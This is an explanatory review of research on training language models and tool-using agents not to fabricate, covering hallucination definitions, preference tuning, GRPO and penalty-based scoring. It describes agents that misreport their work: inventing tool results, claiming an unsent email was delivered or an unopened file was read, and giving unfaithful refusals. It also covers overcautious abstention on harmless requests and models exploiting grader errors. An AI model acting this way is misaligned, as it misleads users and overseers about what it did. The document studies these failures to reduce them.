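# Training agentic language models not to fabricate facts

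## What counts as fabrication, and how post-training changes it

Language models write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They sometimes produce fluent, confident statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. The problem takes further forms in agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account, read the results and continue over several steps. Developers try to reduce fabrication after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

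Suppose a manager at a toolmaker asks an agent to find the company's 2025 sales figure and email it to the board. The agent could skip the search and write a figure based on what it learned in pretraining. It could open the right annual report but copy the figure from the 2024 column. It could call a sales-lookup tool that isn't installed. If the database returns an empty field, the agent could make up a figure, such as £18.3 million. Or it could find the right figure, never send the email, and tell the manager that the board has received it.

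All of these are hallucinations in the broad sense, that is, plausible statements that are false or unsupported but presented as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as one class of error, distinct from others such as spelling mistakes.

### False, unsupported, or both

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to cover false statements about the world in general.

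Two terms from that history are still used. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or the documents the model was given. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". An extrinsic hallucination contradicts facts about the world or has no support in reliable sources, like a wrong birthday for a real person. In the sales task, copying the wrong column is intrinsic and making up a figure from memory is extrinsic.

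*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, draws the second boundary differently. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. By that standard, a model whose data ended in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. This definition has the advantage of separating invention from ignorance of recent events. But few people outside a developer can search a model's training data, and a training method needs a standard that someone can check. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also defines extrinsic hallucination by training data, but checks its model's answers against web pages.

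A claim can be true but unsupported, or false but supported. Bang and colleagues imagine a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place in Cape Town. A user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Paris did host the Games, but the answer is still an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. Similarly, the £18.3 million the agent remembered might be exactly right, but the board would have no way of tracing it. If someone mistyped the figure in the annual report, an agent that copied it faithfully would report a false figure that its source supports.

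Text is grounded when an identified source, document or tool result supports each claim in it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by asking whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. In their example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The claim that he was 25 when the album was released passes, although the reader has to work out his age from the dates. The test does not assess the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues treat as a separate measurement.

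Evaluators therefore have to choose a source of truth before they count hallucinations. If the sales database and the annual report disagree, an agent that follows either one is hallucinating by the standard of the other. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

Finally, abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". A bare "I don't know" contains no claim about the company's sales, so it can't be wrong about them, but a model can still fabricate by inventing a reason for declining.

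### Fabrication in an agent's work

An agent's false claim is often contained in an action. Liu and colleagues describe a web agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent tries to click a Submit button anyway. They distinguish this from a planning error, in which the agent understands the page correctly but chooses a bad action. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) similarly defines hallucination as an action that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, the interaction history or what the agent currently observes.

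Tool hallucination means inventing a tool or its output, or using an irrelevant tool as if it fitted the task. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) separates choosing a tool from filling in its parameters, since an agent can pick a real sales database and then query it with a made-up customer number. One cause it identifies is that agents fail to notice when their tools can't solve the task. If no installed tool holds sales data, for example, any tool the agent calls to get that data will be irrelevant or invented.

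An agent can respond to a broken tool in several ways, so invented results need finer labels. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank balance lookup in which the tool reports success but returns an unreadable string instead of a number. An honest report tells the user what happened. A hedged answer passes on the string with a warning. A fabrication gives a made-up balance, such as $4,182.30, or presents the string as the balance. The paper also describes an "unfaithful refusal", in which the agent says it can't access account balances even though the tool is for looking them up. The paper classes both this refusal and fabrication as dishonest, though a test that checked only for false numbers would miss the refusal.

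*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated if the logs contain no tool output but the final answer asserts a result or action that could only have come from a tool. It does not count refusals or statements of intent ("I will now search").

The email that was never sent is an example of another type of fabrication, the false report of work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in a final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. Its standard example is an agent claiming to have read a file it never opened. The definition does not depend on what the agent intended. The paper separates overclaiming from hallucination because a hallucination has to be checked against the input or world knowledge, while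 an overclaim is checked against the agent's own record of tool calls.

That record is not always enough to judge a report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to add a dropdown menu to a web page. The agent updated one form and the underlying server code, the build succeeded, and it reported that all changes were in place. Other controls on the same page still used plain text boxes. Every step in the log had happened, so to catch the overstatement, a checker would have to compare the work with what the task required.

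### What the training methods do

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates its effect with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A model that has only been pretrained names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and fragments of web text. A post-trained model answers in two sentences and stops. Much the same methods that teach a model to stop there can, in principle, teach it to stop before making a claim it cannot support.

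Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce chosen example answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To teach abstention, a developer might collect questions that the model gets wrong and pair each with "I don't know". Whether an example is good depends on which facts the particular model learned in pretraining. If the example answer contains a fact that the model did not learn then, SFT trains the model to assert things it has no basis for. Chen and colleagues cite this as the reason for keeping unfamiliar facts out of the examples.

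Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers to one prompt, with one marked better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise this quantity, averaged over the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the better answer and y_l the worse. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model before this stage. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference copy. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. For factuality,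 the pair could be two drafts of the sales email, with the more accurate draft marked better. However, the model learns whatever separates the drafts, so if the accurate ones also tend to be shorter, it may learn to be brief.

SFT and DPO usually work from a fixed collection of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as training goes on, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest of its group. The score, or advantage, of answer i is

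$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent answers the sales question four times, with a reward of 1 for the right figure and 0 for anything else. One answer is right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group gives the model nothing to learn from.

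The formula has no term for truth. In this example, "I don't know" earns the same 0 as an invented figure, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. This is why Kalai and colleagues argue that grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing. The method also can't reinforce an answer that never appears in the samples, so if a model never says "I don't know", there are no abstentions to reinforce.

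Most such training also includes a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the reference model. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. A learned reward is accurate only for answers like those its makers collected, so a model that wanders far away may score well for bad reasons. Without the penalty the model may also collapse onto a few high-reward answers. *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty directly into the training loss instead of subtracting it from each reward, which keeps the calculation of the advantage simple. The choice of β matters a good deal when the aim is less fabrication. A large value protects the model's other skills, and with them its old habit of guessing.

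### Checking an answer claim by claim

A reward or a preference label needs a measure of how much of an answer is sound. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single verdict is too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and computes the share that a given knowledge source supports. Min and colleagues applied this to biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. Human annotators split each text into facts, starting from a language model's draft, and other annotators removed irrelevant statements and marked the rest as supported or not. Min and colleagues then automated the work with document retrieval and a language model.

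Imagine that the agent's email to the board makes ten claims:

1. Sales were £18.3 million in 2025.
2. That was 6% more than in 2024.
3. The company shipped 41,200 orders.
4. Cordless drills sold best.
5. Sales of hand saws fell.
6. Most of the growth came from Germany.
7. The company opened a warehouse in Germany.
8. The warehouse opened in March.
9. The company employs 212 people.
10. The finance director has approved the figures.

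The checker compares each claim with the annual report. The report gives growth of 4%, which contradicts claim 2, and does not address claims 6 and 10. It supports the other seven, so the score is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The measure treats the contradicted claim and the two unaddressed ones alike. A checker that looked only for contradictions would flag one claim instead of three.

Min and colleagues state that their score assumes that whether a claim is supported is beyond dispute, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim weighs the same. The last assumption doesn't suit the manager's request, because a wrong sales total would lower the email's score no more than a wrong headcount. The score also excludes answers in which the model abstains, and it measures only precision, the share of the model's claims that have support, so it doesn't account for what the model left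 out.

A judge model is a language model used as a grader. Developers give it instructions, the answer and usually some evidence, and it returns a label or a score. These inputs largely determine what the judge can detect. Smyth and colleagues give their judge the agent's finished work and a list of which files' contents reached the agent and which did not. The judge then decides whether the agent admitted that some contents were missing, failed to mention it, or claimed a full review. Sethi and colleagues include a description of what the tool can do, since without it a judge could only guess whether "I am not able to access account balances" was true. Judges also make errors, and a model trained against a judge can learn to exploit them.

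### What a lower count of false claims can hide

The first difficulty with training against fabrication is that a model can reduce its false claims by saying less. An email that mentioned only the cordless drills would score 100%, but the board would still have no sales figure. Chen and colleagues list the losses that can result, including less informative answers, abstention regardless of how hard the question is, and weaker instruction-following. Abstention does little harm when the model would have been wrong, but otherwise it withholds a correct answer, and a falling hallucination rate doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Liu and colleagues make a related point about their web agent. Admitting uncertainty about the Submit button avoids a false claim, but the payment still doesn't go through.

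Tool use makes fabrication harder to measure, because an agent that calls no tools will never invent one or misreport a result. Asked for the 2025 sales figure, such an agent will either decline, even though the database holds the answer, or reply from memory, which brings back the kind of error the tools were meant to prevent. Rewarding every tool call creates the opposite problem, because it also rewards irrelevant calls, such as checking the calendar for sales figures. A count of invented tools therefore means little unless it is reported with how often the agent used a real tool when the task needed one.

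## Preference tuning on automatic fact checks, 2023 to 2024

In early work on training models against fabrication, in 2023 and 2024, researchers tuned models that wrote biographies and answered questions from memory, without tools. Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates don't describe current models. The training loop and its side effects still matter because later methods reuse the loop or try to repair the side effects.

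The main obstacle at the time was that checking facts by hand was slow and expensive. Min and colleagues reported that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and that annotating 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Preference training needs thousands of comparisons. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used software to check facts, so developers could train directly for factuality.

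### From fact checks to preference pairs

The method needs a list of prompts but no answers written by people. It has four steps:

1. A model writes several answers to each prompt (ten for a biography, six for a medical question), with enough randomness that they differ.
2. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, splits each answer into atomic claims. A scorer rates each claim, and the answer's score is the average.
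3. Every two answers to the same prompt form a pair, with the higher-scoring one marked better. Ten biographies of one person give 45 pairs, minus any ties.
4. The model goes through SFT on all the sampled answers, then DPO on the pairs.

The 296 people in the training set could therefore supply up to 13,320 pairs. The fact-checking happens only during training. Afterwards, the model still writes from memory, without searching.

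Tian and colleagues compared two ways to score claims. FActScore uses a small model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The other method uses no outside source and relies on earlier findings that a large model's confidence in an answer tracks the chance that the answer is right. In this method, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A model then answers the question 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. If 18 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim gets 0.9.

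The confidence score works for subjects that have no good reference text, but it can't distinguish a fact from a misconception that the model repeats every time. The procedure also doesn't compare the largest group with the original claim. A draft that called Ma a flautist would still get 0.9 for that claim, because the score measures the model's confidence that he plays the cello.

The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Llama-2-chat is the version that Meta itself tuned on human preferences.

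| Version of Llama-2 7B | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Llama-2-chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| DPO, Wikipedia score | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| DPO, confidence score | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

The model tuned with the Wikipedia score got 10.5% of its claims wrong in biographies, compared with 25.2% for Llama-2-chat, a 58% reduction. On medical questions, it got 21.7% wrong, compared with 36.4%, a 40% reduction. It also made about two fewer correct claims per biography than Llama-2-chat, but more than the SFT model it started from.

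Training on the confidence score removed almost as many errors from the biographies as training on the Wikipedia score, but left them with nearly six fewer correct claims. With the older Llama-1, wrong claims in medical answers rose from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer. The confidence scores were computed from Llama-1 samples in every experiment, even when the model being trained was Llama-2.

FActScore was used both to set the reward and to grade the result, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to check Llama-1's answers against the relevant Wikipedia articles. By their ratings, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers. Most of the gain was therefore real, at least for subjects with a Wikipedia page, which were the only ones tested. The tuned models still made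 things up. One wrote in a sample biography that Greta Gerwig was nominated for the Best Actress Oscar for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

### Learning facts the model did not have

These models trained on drafts that language models had written from memory. Answers from a writer who knows more, such as an expert or a model with a search engine, may contain facts that the model being trained lacks. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on the effects of training on such facts.

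The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions built from Wikidata, such as "Where is Benedict located?" To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one 170 times with varying example prompts. A fact counted as "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer, and as "highly known" if its top answer was right under every prompt. They then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varied the share of unknown facts, and tested the trained models on questions about other people and places.

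The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them changed little. Gekhman and colleagues kept training for 50 passes, by which time the model could reproduce every example. Accuracy then fell, and it fell further in sets with more unknown facts. A simple linear formula fitted the pattern well:

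$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and the two N terms count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. By this formula, learning the unknown half of an evenly mixed set causes a drop of about 4 percentage points. The measured drop was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. Accuracy on test questions about highly known facts, which the model had reliably got right before, fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from training. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming a company's founder.

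Either stopping training early or filtering out the unknown facts avoids most of this. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know", much as in R-Tuning, a 2023 method for teaching refusal. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of all questions. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers therefore fell from 57 to about 22, and right answers from 43 to about 36.

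### Why imitating a better-informed writer can backfire

PaLM 2-S placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but the training answer was Hubbard County. A person who wrote that answer could have looked it up, but the model is trained only on the question and the answer, and SFT rewards it for producing the name. Nothing in the example shows whether someone checked the fact or guessed it. Over thousands of such examples, the model learns to answer new questions with a specific name even when nothing in its knowledge supports one. Gekhman and colleagues trace this conjecture to several researchers, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

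In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) at Meta and two universities had Llama-2 7B write biographies with and without a search system. With search, 55.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 39.1% from memory. They then trained one copy of the model on each set of biographies, and neither copy had search. The copy trained on the biographies written with search got 35.7% of its claims right, and the copy trained on those written from memory got 37.9%.

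DPO made the difference much larger. When the preferred biography in each pair was written with search and the rejected one from memory, the score fell to 23.5%, with 34.9 wrong claims per biography. When the model wrote both from memory and FActScore was used to choose the preferred one, as in the method of Tian and colleagues, the score rose to 41.6%, even though this training text was less accurate.

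*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports the same explanation. It found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. If those answers are "I don't know", the model is more likely to respond that way too.

Later work suggests that imitation is only part of the cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the earlier result on newer models, with a loss of about 15 points on facts that the model had known. Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million facts about realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while a million about codes lowered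 it by at most 4. A habit of guessing alone would not explain this difference, because the model knew nothing about either set and both should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer about Milan towards Greece.

They also cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model, much as a KL penalty does, for moving its output probabilities away from those of a frozen earlier copy. The model still learned the new facts.

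However, Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, which measures forgetting but not whether the model also guesses more about things it never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide some evidence that it does. They trained Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, on sets of answers with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, and varied whether the model knew the claims in the other answers. After training on known rather than unknown claims, the model declined 214 of 500 biography requests instead of 4, and the supported share of its claims was 51.8% instead of 39.1%. The answers with known claims were also somewhat longer, so the two sets differed in more than whether the model knew the claims. Examples of refusal seem to have little effect when the rest of the training set shows the model asserting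 things it doesn't know. Both explanations are probably right, each for a different kind of error.

### How ordinary instruction tuning adds errors

Developers usually train a model to follow all kinds of instructions, first with SFT on answers written by people and then with preference pairs that favour the more helpful answer. Lin and colleagues found that both stages made Llama-2 70B less accurate. The human answers in the first stage contained facts that were new to the model. The second stage used a judge that gave points for relevance and coverage, and such judges tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Longer answers contain more claims, and a model that has already stated what it knows about an obscure actor can only add guesses. In biographies, the second stage added on average 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones.

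*FLAME* changes both stages, but only for instructions that call for facts. The model itself classifies the instructions. For example, it counts a request for a brief history of coffee as factual, but not a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

In the first stage, Lin and colleagues pair the 1,013 factual instructions with answers that the pretrained model wrote from memory after seeing five human examples. They keep the human answers for the other 2,187 instructions. In the second stage, they keep the usual helpfulness pairs and add 4,211 pairs in which an automatic checker, using Wikipedia, picked the more accurate answer. They discard any factuality pair whose two answers differ by more than half a point on a five-point helpfulness scale, because the model might otherwise learn to be unhelpful as well as accurate.

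The table gives the number of claims per biography and each version's win rate against the standard two-stage model on Alpaca Eval, which uses 805 general instructions and GPT-4 as the judge. The standard model's own win rate is 50% because it is compared with itself.

| Version of Llama-2 70B | Correct | Wrong | FActScore | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
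| Standard SFT, then standard DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Standard SFT, then DPO on factuality pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| *FLAME* SFT | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% | 29.1% |
| *FLAME* SFT, then *FLAME* DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

The full method produced 6.5 fewer wrong claims per biography than the standard recipe and kept the model equally helpful. Training on factuality pairs alone produced even fewer wrong claims but made the model noticeably less helpful. Lin and colleagues liken this variant to the approach of Tian and colleagues, whom they criticise for not measuring the loss of helpfulness. The second stage of *FLAME* reduced the damage from helpfulness training but still raised wrong claims from 19.5 to 28.5.

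The first stage may also depend on how much the model knows. Becker and colleagues repeated this stage on Qwen 3 4B and found no gain over standard SFT, with FActScores of 33.4% and 34.1% on biographies. They point out that a model's own answers contain false claims, which training on those answers may reinforce. This is probably a bigger problem for a model with 4 billion parameters than for one with 70 billion.

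### The limits of fixed pairs

Neither score Tian and colleagues used measures what an answer leaves out, and their pairing rule did nothing to stop the model from learning to write less. For Llama-1, training on the confidence score cut wrong claims per biography from 12.16 to 2.94, but also correct ones from 13.78 to 10.59. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) later addressed this by using only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10% and whose accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points.

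A single label on a whole answer is also imprecise. If the better of two biographies has eight true claims and two false ones, DPO makes all ten more likely relative to the worse biography. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore checks each sentence and learns only from the correct sentences in the better answer and the incorrect ones in the worse answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses pairs in ordinary preference data where the preferred answer is less factual. Labels from automatic checkers can also be wrong. Lin and colleagues found that their checker's ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with a human ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

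Developers should want some loss of detail. Lin and colleagues report that their model wrote less about little-known people, the subjects about whom it had invented the most. But the same caution can spread to tasks that don't need it. Becker and colleagues removed every claim from the training answers that the base model couldn't consistently recall. In the biographies that the resulting model agreed to write, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But it declined 252 of 500 requests, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing that didn't require factual accuracy.

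The early studies tested few other skills. Tian and colleagues evaluated biographies, medical answers and conversational tone. Lin and colleagues added general instructions and a test of common misconceptions. Neither study tested mathematics or programming, or gave the model tools. The preference pairs were fixed before DPO began, so they could not correct new mistakes that the model developed during training. By 2025, Chen and colleagues were using DPO as a baseline, and it performed worse than online reinforcement learning.

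## Scoring rules that make guessing costly

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that better training methods won't be enough to prevent fabrication while developers compare models by accuracy, because teaching a model to decline when unsure tends to lower its score. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty before it answers.

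### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

The paper begins with a proof that pretraining leads to some false statements even when the training text contains none. The proof compares writing text with a task that is in some sense easier, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

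$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test items the model misclassifies. |V| is the number of valid statements, which is often much smaller than |E|. For example, a person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero.

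The factor of two comes from the false statements that the model wrongly accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, but the model accepts a statement only if its probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, which is twice that share. So the model's error rate in writing is at least about double its error rate in sorting.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't tell true from false unless it has seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get countries' capitals wrong, because those appear in the data many times. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

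The proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, but its probabilities no longer match those of ordinary text, so δ is large. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, and the rest of the paper is about why it hasn't moved models further.

### Why it pays to guess

Most benchmarks, like the earlier GRPO example, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Every question has some answer that would earn the point, so whatever the model believes, at least one answer must have some chance of being right. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

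The argument also holds for agents with search tools. If the toolmaker's agent queries the sales database and gets nothing back, naming a figure still gives it a higher expected score than reporting the failure.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They include multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the repair. An agent that admits it couldn't find the fault gets the same zero as one that submits a broken repair. The exception is WildBench, where a judge model marks answers from 1 to 10. A model that admits ignorance can earn some points there, but possibly fewer than one that gives a fair answer containing hallucinations. Judge models also grade some of the other nine, and they sometimes accept a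 wrong answer, which slightly raises the expected score from guessing.

The survey shows what the leaderboards reward, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from them. Leaderboards are a plausible cause because developers choose data, model designs and training algorithms by their effect on such scores, but this work includes no experiment comparing models trained on each kind of score.

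### Putting a price on errors

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. Kalai and colleagues choose a confidence target t, and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The expected score then becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when it is more than t confident, and otherwise decline.

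Suppose the agent's search has failed, and it is 60% confident in the £18.3 million it remembers from pretraining. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the agent should tell the manager that it couldn't find the figure. With a target of 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the expected score is +0.2, so the agent should answer.

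The September 2025 version of the paper mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for a confidence target of 0.75. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above two-thirds confidence, so a model that was 70% sure could gain by ignoring the instruction. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), correctly pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 3.

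The revised paper mostly uses a different wording, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. These scores are the original ones shifted and rescaled, so the same choices are best under both versions, and GRPO would compute identical advantages from either.

Exams penalised wrong answers long before language models existed. The American SAT used to, and several Indian entrance exams still do. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often scores better when it is low, and a model that guesses rarely scores better when it is high. Developers have no agreed way to choose between them. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can score best at every level by guessing less as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural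 calibration. An evaluator can test for it by counting right and wrong answers at several penalty levels, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

### Two OpenAI models rescored

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Two of OpenAI's small models have almost the same accuracy on it, according to Kalai and colleagues' OpenAI page about the research. The table gives the models' results per 100 questions, then their total scores under three penalties.

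| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order, and that threshold corresponds to a confidence target of only 4%. A user would have to be almost indifferent to false answers to prefer o4-mini.

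Even so, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores below zero, so with a penalty of 1 it would have scored higher by declining every question. It was right on 46% of the questions it answered, and it needed more than 50% to score above zero. Neither model was told of a penalty when it took the test, so the rescoring shows how the ranking depends on the rule but not how the models would behave under it. The revised paper reports that when the prompt stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that o4-mini's small lead came from more frequent guessing rather than greater knowledge.

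### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether their proposal would change which methods developers adopt. They applied a simple consistency check to four leading models of late 2025. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it declines. The table shows the results per 100 SimpleQA questions when the prompt contained no scoring rule. The counts of wrong answers follow from the scores in the paper.

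| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. Most users would accept that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

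Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring in the prompt, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for errors. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty. The result at zero is weaker evidence because the models were told never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers where it would otherwise have declined. That improvement shows only that a second attempt helps. At a penalty of 1, the check had already improved all four models' scores without any rule in the prompt, so penalizing errors is enough to reverse that comparison.

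The benefit of stating the rule is clearer when the models didn't use the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated the rule, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. The models adjust to a stated penalty, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

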